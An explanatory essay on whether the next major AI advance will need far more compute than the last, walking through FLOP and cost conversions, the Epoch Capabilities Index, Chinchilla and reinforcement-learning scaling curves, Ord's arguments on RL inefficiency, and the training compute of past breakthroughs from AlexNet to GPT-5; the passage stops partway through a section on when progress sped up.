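# Whether the next major AI breakthrough will need much more compute than the last, and who could then lead

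## What counts as a breakthrough, as compute and as leading

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, a very long calculation that adjusts them slightly each time the model processes text or attempts a task. Compute means the amount of calculation. More compute has generally produced better models, but it is expensive, so forecasters ask whether the next large advance will need far more of it than the last one did. If so, the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs seem well placed to lead; otherwise, smaller developers have a better chance.

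The trouble is that "breakthrough", "compute" and "leading" each have several meanings, and a forecaster can reach either answer by picking among them.

### FLOP, chips and days

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes so many of them that people usually write the total as a power of ten. For example, 1e26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 1e27 FLOP is a thousand times as much compute as 1e24.

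MIT FutureTech's essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that training a current frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) takes around 1e26 FLOP. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the essay assumes they reach 40% of the peak. At that speed, the training would take a single H100 about 70 million hours, or 8,000 years, and a hundred thousand H100s 29 days. The same assumptions, with a rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, give the following conversions.

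| Compute | H100 chip-hours | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 7 hours | $1 million |
| 1e25 FLOP | 7 million | 3 days | $10.5 million |
| 1e26 FLOP | 70 million | 29 days | $105 million |
| 1e27 FLOP | 700 million | 292 days | $1.05 billion |

The dollar column is the least certain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same calculation, dividing the FLOP by the chip's useful operations per hour and multiplying by the hourly price. But for a chip with the same peak speed, they allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, 1e26 FLOP costs between about $120 million and $560 million.

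Hardware also improves, which lowers the cost of each operation. MIT FutureTech estimates that 1e26 FLOP would have cost $12 billion in present-day money on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012. A model that takes ten times the FLOP of its predecessor therefore need not cost ten times as much, so anyone who claims that a breakthrough will need "much more compute" should specify whether they mean operations or dollars.

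### Where the compute goes

All these conversions cover only the final training run that produces a released model. Before that run, researchers train small models to compare ideas and larger ones to check that a promising idea still works at scale. They also generate artificial training data and train some models that are never released. The FLOP used for all this work are research compute.

The final run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Training compute is the total compute used in both stages.

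A FLOP of RL tends to cost more than a FLOP of pretraining, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be rewarded, and chips generate text at low utilisation. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation for RL than for pretraining. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the same number of operations would occupy the chips for four times as long, so two developers could report equal training compute but have spent very different amounts.

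Once the model is in use, every answer requires inference compute. A short reply takes very little, but the total grows when the model reasons at length before answering and when millions of people use it. Models often score higher when they reason for longer, so part of an apparent advance may come from computation done after training.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The final run's share of the actual FLOP could well be higher than its share of spending, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

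The shares also depend on which runs count as training. In its OpenAI estimate, the research organisation Epoch AI counted only the final run that produced each released version, and left out the "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for it. Counting those as training would give a larger figure for training and a smaller one for research.

Whether a better model needed more compute than its predecessor can depend on which kind of compute is counted. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

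### A new method or a measured jump

The transformer is the standard example of a breakthrough in method. Researchers, most of them at Google, published this neural network design in 2017. In a transformer, each word in a passage can draw information directly from other words, and the network learns how much weight to give each of them. The leading text networks before it processed one word after another, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. Nearly all of today's large language models use some form of the transformer. Researchers can describe a method like this in a paper, and other people can try it on a small model.

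In the other sense, a breakthrough is a result, where a model turns out to be well above the trend in capability. This doesn't require a new invention, since the developer may simply have trained a bigger model. It does require a trend to compare the model with, which is difficult to establish because a test (benchmark) that separates this year's models soon becomes too easy for all of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical method behind it. Each model has one number for capability. Each benchmark has a number for difficulty and another for its slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

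score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above it 98%. The second unit of progress hardly shows on that benchmark. It would show clearly on a harder one.

A computer then searches for the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. Models with scores on both an old test and a new one link the two tests, so the method can compare models with no test in common. Ho and colleagues' original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

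Epoch AI sets the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

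The ECI reduces capability to one number, so a specialised model may score low and still be excellent in its own field. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the frontier than they are, which matters for any claim about how fast others catch up.

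In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above what the earlier trend would have predicted. A trend line from Epoch AI gives about 168 for that week and rises by 14 points a year, so the six-point lead equals about five months of ordinary progress.

That jump is respectable but not overwhelming. The 90% prediction interval around the line runs from 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at its upper edge. The comparison is also loose, because Epoch AI fitted the line to data from 1 September, and its *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November on moving the index to a new statistical model.

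The same data also show a change in the rate of progress. The best ECI score rose about 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterward. The change coincided with OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No single release had to score far above the trend for progress to speed up, so a forecaster who watches only for sudden jumps could miss a breakthrough of this sort.

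### Effective compute

Better methods and more compute can substitute for each other to some degree, and effective compute puts the two into one figure:

E = C × A

C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods or data have cut the compute needed for a given performance since some reference date. If a developer uses 1e26 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those at the reference date, then E = 1e26 × 4 = 4e26. The same performance would have taken 4e26 FLOP with the old methods.

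Suppose the next breakthrough needs ten times the effective compute (E) of the last one. If methods don't improve, training compute (C) has to rise tenfold. If the efficiency of methods (A) rises fivefold in the meantime, C only has to double. So "the next breakthrough needs ten times more" can be true of E but far too high for C, which is what developers pay for. The growth rate of A has to be measured, and treating A as one factor for runs of every size is a simplification.

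### Discovering, training and reproducing

Even when the kind of compute is settled, it is still unclear whose compute to count, and from when. There are three separate amounts: what it takes to find the method, what it takes to train a frontier model with it, perhaps at a different developer, and what other developers later need to match that model.

Suppose a laboratory used 1e26 FLOP to train its last model. Its researchers then try 300 ideas in small runs of 1e22 FLOP each, and one idea works. The whole search uses 3e24 FLOP, or 3% of the last model's training compute. At the rates in the table above, that costs about $3 million, so a university group could have made the discovery. To get a model that beats every rival, however, the laboratory must use the idea in a run of 1e27 FLOP. That is ten times the compute of its last model and costs over a billion dollars, which a university group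 could not afford.

Eighteen months later, a competitor wants to catch up. It knows which of the 300 ideas works, so it can skip the search. General improvements in methods have made training four times as efficient, so the competitor matches the original model with 2.5e26 FLOP, at a cost of about $260 million.

Discovery would instead take more compute than the final run if the good idea showed no benefit in any run smaller than 1e25 FLOP. Trying all 300 ideas at that size would take 3e27 FLOP, three times as much as the final run. Only the richest laboratories could then make the discovery, and a competitor that heard which idea worked would save far more compute than in the earlier case.

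Information of that sort can spread in many ways. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, and studying a released model's behaviour for hints of how its makers built it. A competitor can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Sometimes it helps a competitor just to know that something is possible.

### Leading

A company can lead by being first with an idea, as Google was with the transformer. Its researchers published the design, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

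Most people take leading in AI to mean having the best model, but which model is best depends on the measure. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, it topped the ECI at 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. The value of a lead also depends on its length, which could be three months or three years. This length is called the follower lag, the time between the first model to reach some level of capability and the first model from another developer to match it.

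A company could also lead by earning the most from AI. Customers pay for work, and even the best available model may not do it well enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A cheaper model that is good enough for a common task, or one inside software that people already use, may bring in more money than the model with the highest score. High revenue doesn't guarantee a profit, however. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

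## How much better a model gets with ten times the compute

Researchers know fairly exactly how much a model improves with ten times the compute in pretraining. They have trained hundreds of models of different sizes, measured how well each one predicts, and found smooth curves that hold over several orders of magnitude. They call these curves scaling laws, although they are only patterns in data. The curves for reinforcement learning and long reasoning are newer and are based on much less evidence.

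### Pretraining: a power law with a floor

A developer has to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. The size of a model is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The amount of text is the number of tokens, D, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment, so

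C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5.9e23 FLOP.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built Chinchilla to test a formula that they had fitted to more than 400 smaller training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the floor on that loss, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the last is the loss added by training on too little text. These two terms together make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the amount of training text grow.

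The published exponents were 0.34 and 0.28. Ten times the parameters would therefore multiply the size penalty by 10^−0.34, or 0.46, and ten times the text would multiply the data penalty by 10^−0.28, or 0.52. Doing both would take a hundred times the compute, however. A developer with only ten times as much has to split the increase, and under the best split both penalties shrink by the same proportion:

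reducible loss ∝ C^−(αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Since 10^−0.154 is 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

These exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and that rounding β to two decimals had made the predictions even worse. The original formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla.

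| | Published fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for text, β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected formula makes compute somewhat more productive, but it also raises the floor, which leaves less loss to remove. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which 0.157 was reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part to 0.104, a hundred times to 0.069 and a thousand times to 0.046.

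Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same proportion of the remaining loss and multiplies the cost by ten. At the rental prices in the previous section, going from 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP adds about $945 million. The absolute reduction in loss shrinks with each step, and the third step lowers loss by less than half as much as the first.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice on how to split compute. The 20-token rule gives only the lowest loss for a given training budget, though, and few developers now aim for that. They deliberately train smaller models on far more text because a small model is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Part of their training compute therefore goes toward lowering running costs rather than improving the model, and a comparison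 of training compute alone will not reflect this.

The power law also assumes that the text doesn't run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e27 FLOP needs a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens of text. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* lists two large models from 2025, Qwen 3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout, trained on 40 trillion. According to research the essay cites, developers can repeat text about five times with little harm, so the shortage won't limit training immediately. Once it does, extra compute can still reduce the penalty for limited model size, but it does much less to reduce the penalty for limited data.

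### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

A thousandfold increase in compute that lowers the loss only from 1.97 to 1.86 can still greatly improve a model's predictions of the hardest tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Most tokens are easy, such as the end of a common phrase, and models learned to predict them long ago. Most of what they still have to learn concerns a minority of hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the right function in a program, so even a large improvement on those barely changes the average.

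DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, just over 1% above Chinchilla's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher.

Long tasks magnify small differences further. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.5% it finishes 61%. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it explains how halving a model's error rate can take it from nearly useless to useful at a job.

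The formula gives the loss that a bigger training run will reach, but forecasters still have to guess which tasks the model will be able to do at that loss.

### The Bitter Lesson

The case for expecting compute to matter predates Chinchilla. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern several times. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, but then a simpler method that could use far more computation overtook it.

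Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

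This record is a strong guide to which methods will win, but a much weaker one to which companies will. Sutton bases his argument on the falling cost of computation, which eventually gives everyone more of it. A researcher could agree with him completely and conclude that the best plan is to find a scalable method on a small machine and wait for computation to get cheaper. Sutton doesn't claim that whoever owns the most chips at a given date will find the method. He also gives no numbers, so a forecaster can't use the essay to estimate whether the next advance will take twice the compute or a thousand times as much.

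Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that methods which look better in small runs can turn out worse in large ones. If this is common, it could affect who leads, because a small laboratory may pick the wrong method and never learn of its mistake. They warn that relying on large experiments sidelines most academic researchers, and in much of the paper they try to make small experiments informative again.

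### Reinforcement learning: a curve with a ceiling

In their experiments, which took more than 400,000 chip-hours, Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for correct answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps. They then fitted this curve, in which the letters A and B have new meanings:

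R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Pretraining gains don't follow a curve like this. In one set of tests, the best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute centred on C_mid takes the model from 9% of its total gain to 91%, and the next tenfold increase adds only the last 9%. Ten times the RL compute can therefore improve a model greatly or very little, depending on where on the curve the developer starts.

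The researchers ran their final recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000 chip-hours and fitted the curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed it closely. Some changes of method raised the ceiling, which adding compute to the old method could not do. Calculating the model's final output at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only ±0.02. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model approach its ceiling faster. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model's result with a sixth of the RL compute.

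*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ceiling is harder to locate than this implies. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model and fitted both the S-shaped curve above and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps. Both fitted almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming flattened out, as the S-curve predicts. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tasks than for mathematics. A laboratory whose results so far fit a straight line may therefore still reach a plateau by the time it doubles its compute.

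In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied RL without a language model, in two video-game environments. They had the trained agents compete on the same game levels and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system. Ten times the compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead beats the lower-rated agent about four times in five. The researchers could extrapolate the Elo trend to up to a hundred times more compute, but the ordinary game score was far less predictable. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with the compute budget. They argue that not every environment will have a scaling law.

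Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it can already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL the model usually did better on its first attempt at mathematics problems but solved fewer of them within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle where the original model rarely succeeded, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. RL seems able to either narrow or expand the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the task.

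### Ord's argument that RL is the expensive axis

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) makes the best-known case that scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) can't improve models much further. Ord starts from two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

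He then converts this into generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step through inference takes about 1,000 times the compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching the step through RL would take about 1,000,000 times the compute.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) attributes this inefficiency to how little information a reward contains. Pretraining corrects the model at every token. In RL on a long task, the model may write a million tokens before receiving a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RL on such tasks provides around a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

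Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few data points and that OpenAI removed the compute figures from their axes. More importantly, better methods can make the slope steeper. ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as fast as the curve for GRPO, a common earlier method, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

This objection weakens Ord's figure of a million more than it may seem to, because the figure comes from doubling an exponent, which greatly magnifies any error in the slope. If RL had twice the slope that he reads off the charts, it would match inference, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times the RL compute, which is still expensive, instead of 1,000,000 times. Ord also expected in November 2025 that only another jump or two in reasoning remained before cheap RL scaling ended. A year later the best ECI score was above its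 earlier trend, although developers don't reveal how much of that came from RL.

### Reasoning for longer

The charts that Ord uses also show the usual pattern, in which a model's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens over the middle range. Going from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in tokens means gaining 30 points per tenfold increase. A model that scores 20% with 1,000 tokens would score 50% with 10,000 and 80% with 100,000. The first 30 points would take 9,000 extra tokens and the next 30 would take 90,000. The line has to bend eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

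The point at which extra compute starts to help less depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that their accuracy levelled off below 1e16 FLOP per question on easier mathematics tests, and at much higher compute on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, more reasoning stopped helping.

The range over which more inference compute helps may be growing for the strongest models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested frontier models on seven benchmarks at different compute budgets and found that low-budget tests can miss abilities that appear only at higher budgets. Such tests may miss more as models improve. This also makes it harder to measure how far followers lag behind the leader, because two models that tie on a short test could be far apart when both run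 for a day.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all queries but must pay for inference on each one. It found little sign that larger models needed fewer tokens in the model family it studied. Ord gives an example in which RL added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but most of the improvement required about 30 times as much reasoning per answer. That may be worth paying for someone with a single valuable problem, but a company with a billion users would have to pay it for all of them.

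The cost of a fixed level of capability falls five to ten times a year, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The April 2025 model used 43 million tokens, while the December 2025 model used 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a penalty on thinking time during RL. The model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. But prices fall for capabilities that models have already reached, so anyone who wants the best result available today still has to pay for long reasoning at current prices.

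### Does a new axis reset the price of progress?

When developers began using RL to train reasoning, they used almost no compute for it compared with pretraining. That low starting point matters more than the slope of the curve. The table shows a hypothetical developer that keeps pretraining compute fixed and raises RL compute tenfold at each step.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
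|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together less than double the total compute, but the fourth multiplies it by nearly ten. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was near the top of the table, with RL compute that Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ord cites an xAI chart which suggests that Grok 4 had reached the middle row by July 2025.

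On this arithmetic alone, a new axis only delays the rise in price. It would reset the price if gains from RL made further pretraining unnecessary, but the best evidence suggests they don't. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Using chess let them test 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles a model solved, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with lower pretraining loss also did better after RL, almost without exception at the highest RL budgets.

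As budgets grew, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% in a 20-million-parameter model. But starting RL early on a weak model gave poor results, so the extra RL came on top of substantial pretraining. RL depended on pretraining in the same way in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Both experiments are tiny by frontier standards, and the best shares for a large model could be quite different.

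So I doubt that RL has much changed how quickly capability improves with compute in the long run. It gave a one-time improvement at every level of compute, for little money, and developers now make further gains by scaling compute in two ways that depend on each other.

The next such lift could matter more if it comes when compute is growing slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55 times a year, and that this would fall to about 1.4 times a year if spending stopped rising. A tenfold increase takes less than two years at the faster rate and almost seven at the slower one. During those seven years, a new axis whose early steps need very little compute would be the quickest way forward, and developers without the largest data centres could take those steps too.

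## How much compute earlier breakthroughs used

Like reasoning models, some other advances began with very little compute. The table lists ten systems that people often call breakthroughs. The last column compares each system's training compute with that of the largest other known run from about the same date.

| Date | System and developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Relative to the largest other run |
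|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 5e17 | Calculated from disclosed hardware and time | about 1 |
| June 2017 | Transformer, Google | 2.3e19 | Disclosed | about 1/10,000 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind | 2e23 to 3e23 | Outside estimates | largest of its time |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 3.1e23 | Disclosed | 1 to 1.5 |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2, DeepMind | 3e21 | Calculated from disclosed hardware and time | about 1/100 |
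| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | 2.1e25 | Outside estimate | about 8 |
| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI | about 4e25 | Outside estimate, speculative | about 0.8 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, OpenAI | 6e25 to 6e26 | Conflicting outside estimates | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | about 4e25 | Outside estimate, speculative | about 0.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, OpenAI | 6.6e25 | Outside estimate | about 0.13 |

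Only the figures for the transformer and GPT-3 come directly from the developers. The figure for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, is an estimate based on its reported training time of five to six days on two graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the cards averaged a third of that speed, training used about 5e17 FLOP.

OpenAI stopped publishing such figures for its leading models after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. For some other models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It gives no figure for o1 or o3, because inference compute raises their scores so much that this method would be misleading. The table's figures for o1 and o3 are the sum of an estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built them on, and a guess about the RL stage.

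Epoch AI grades the figures in its database by how far off they could be. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 in the last column is therefore within the margin of error. The transformer's figure of one ten-thousandth would still be far below 1 even if it were off by a factor of 30.

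### Bigger runs and better designs

GPT-3 is the clearest case of a breakthrough from scale. It used about 160 times the training compute of GPT-2 and largely the same design, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4 used roughly 68 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so better methods may explain some of its improvement. Even so, nobody outside the company could have reached that level cheaply in 2023.

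The transformer, by contrast, needed relatively little compute. Google's researchers trained the larger of their two original models in three and a half days on eight chips. It beat the best previous system for English-to-French translation, a combination of several networks, with about a fiftieth of the compute. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 10,000 times as much compute as that transformer.

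AlphaFold 2 also needed little compute. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and in November 2020 it far outperformed every other entrant in a blind test of protein structure prediction. The final training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, or roughly 3e21 FLOP. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, that much compute would cost around $3,000.

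The low training cost leaves out the prior knowledge and data that AlphaFold 2 relied on. DeepMind designed the network around what biologists know about proteins. For example, it compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that change together across species often touch each other. It also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public database. A group with $3,000 but no such data could not have built it. AlphaFold 2 is also a specialized model, so it shows that a breakthrough in one field can be cheap to train, but it is much weaker evidence about general models.

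AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are harder to classify. Networks of AlexNet's type had existed since the 1980s, and AlexNet succeeded because it was a large one, trained on graphics cards with 1.2 million labelled images. Its training used little compute by later standards but a lot for a neural network in 2012. AlphaGo Zero combined a new method with the largest training run of its time, although a smaller run was enough to show that the method worked. After three days of training, a smaller version won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The number of practice games and the size of the network suggest that this version used about a tenth of the compute of the final 40-day run.

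### Reasoning models: a cheap stage on an expensive base

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it made by putting an existing language model through a long stage of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes this stage as feedback on the model's solutions to difficult problems. According to OpenAI, the model learned to notice its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed.

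The full version of o1, released that December, scored about 143 on the ECI, against 129 for the latest GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports large gains on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and attributes them to a better method rather than much more training compute. Some of the gain came from inference compute, since o1 writes far more before it answers.

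Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of OpenAI's early reasoning models used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. Elsewhere it uses 10% for o3. Ord notes that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, which would put o1 at about 1%. He also finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on two benchmarks. The token gap between o1 and o3 was about the same, so GPT-5 may have used about ten times as much RL compute as o3.

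These estimates give a rough reconstruction, if all three models had a base the size of GPT-4o.

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Base plus RL (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | small | 3.8e25 | 129 |
| o1 | 3.8e23 | 3.8e25 | 143 |
| o3 | 3.8e24 | 4.2e25 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8e25 | 7.6e25 | 150 |
| After another tenfold increase | 3.8e26 | 4.2e26 | |

Several of these numbers are guesses, but the total for GPT-5 is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 6.6e25 FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in January 2025 that spending on reasoning training had so far reached about $1 million per model. That would buy an amount of compute similar to that in the o1 row. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites the same sum for the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1.

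A chart that OpenAI showed at o3's launch covers four tenfold increases in RL compute, three for o1 and one for o3. Over that range, the score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88%. Together, these increases added perhaps a tenth to the compute already used to train the base model. A further tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5 would have multiplied total training compute by more than five.

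Whether o1 needed much compute therefore depends on whether the developer already had a base model. OpenAI had GPT-4o, so the extra stage took very little additional compute. Unless it used someone else's open-weight model, a developer starting from nothing would also have had to train a base model, which took a hundred times as much compute as the extra stage.

### When progress sped up

Progress across the whole field sped up around the time the new stage began. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines beat one in 80% or 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the statistical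 criterion.

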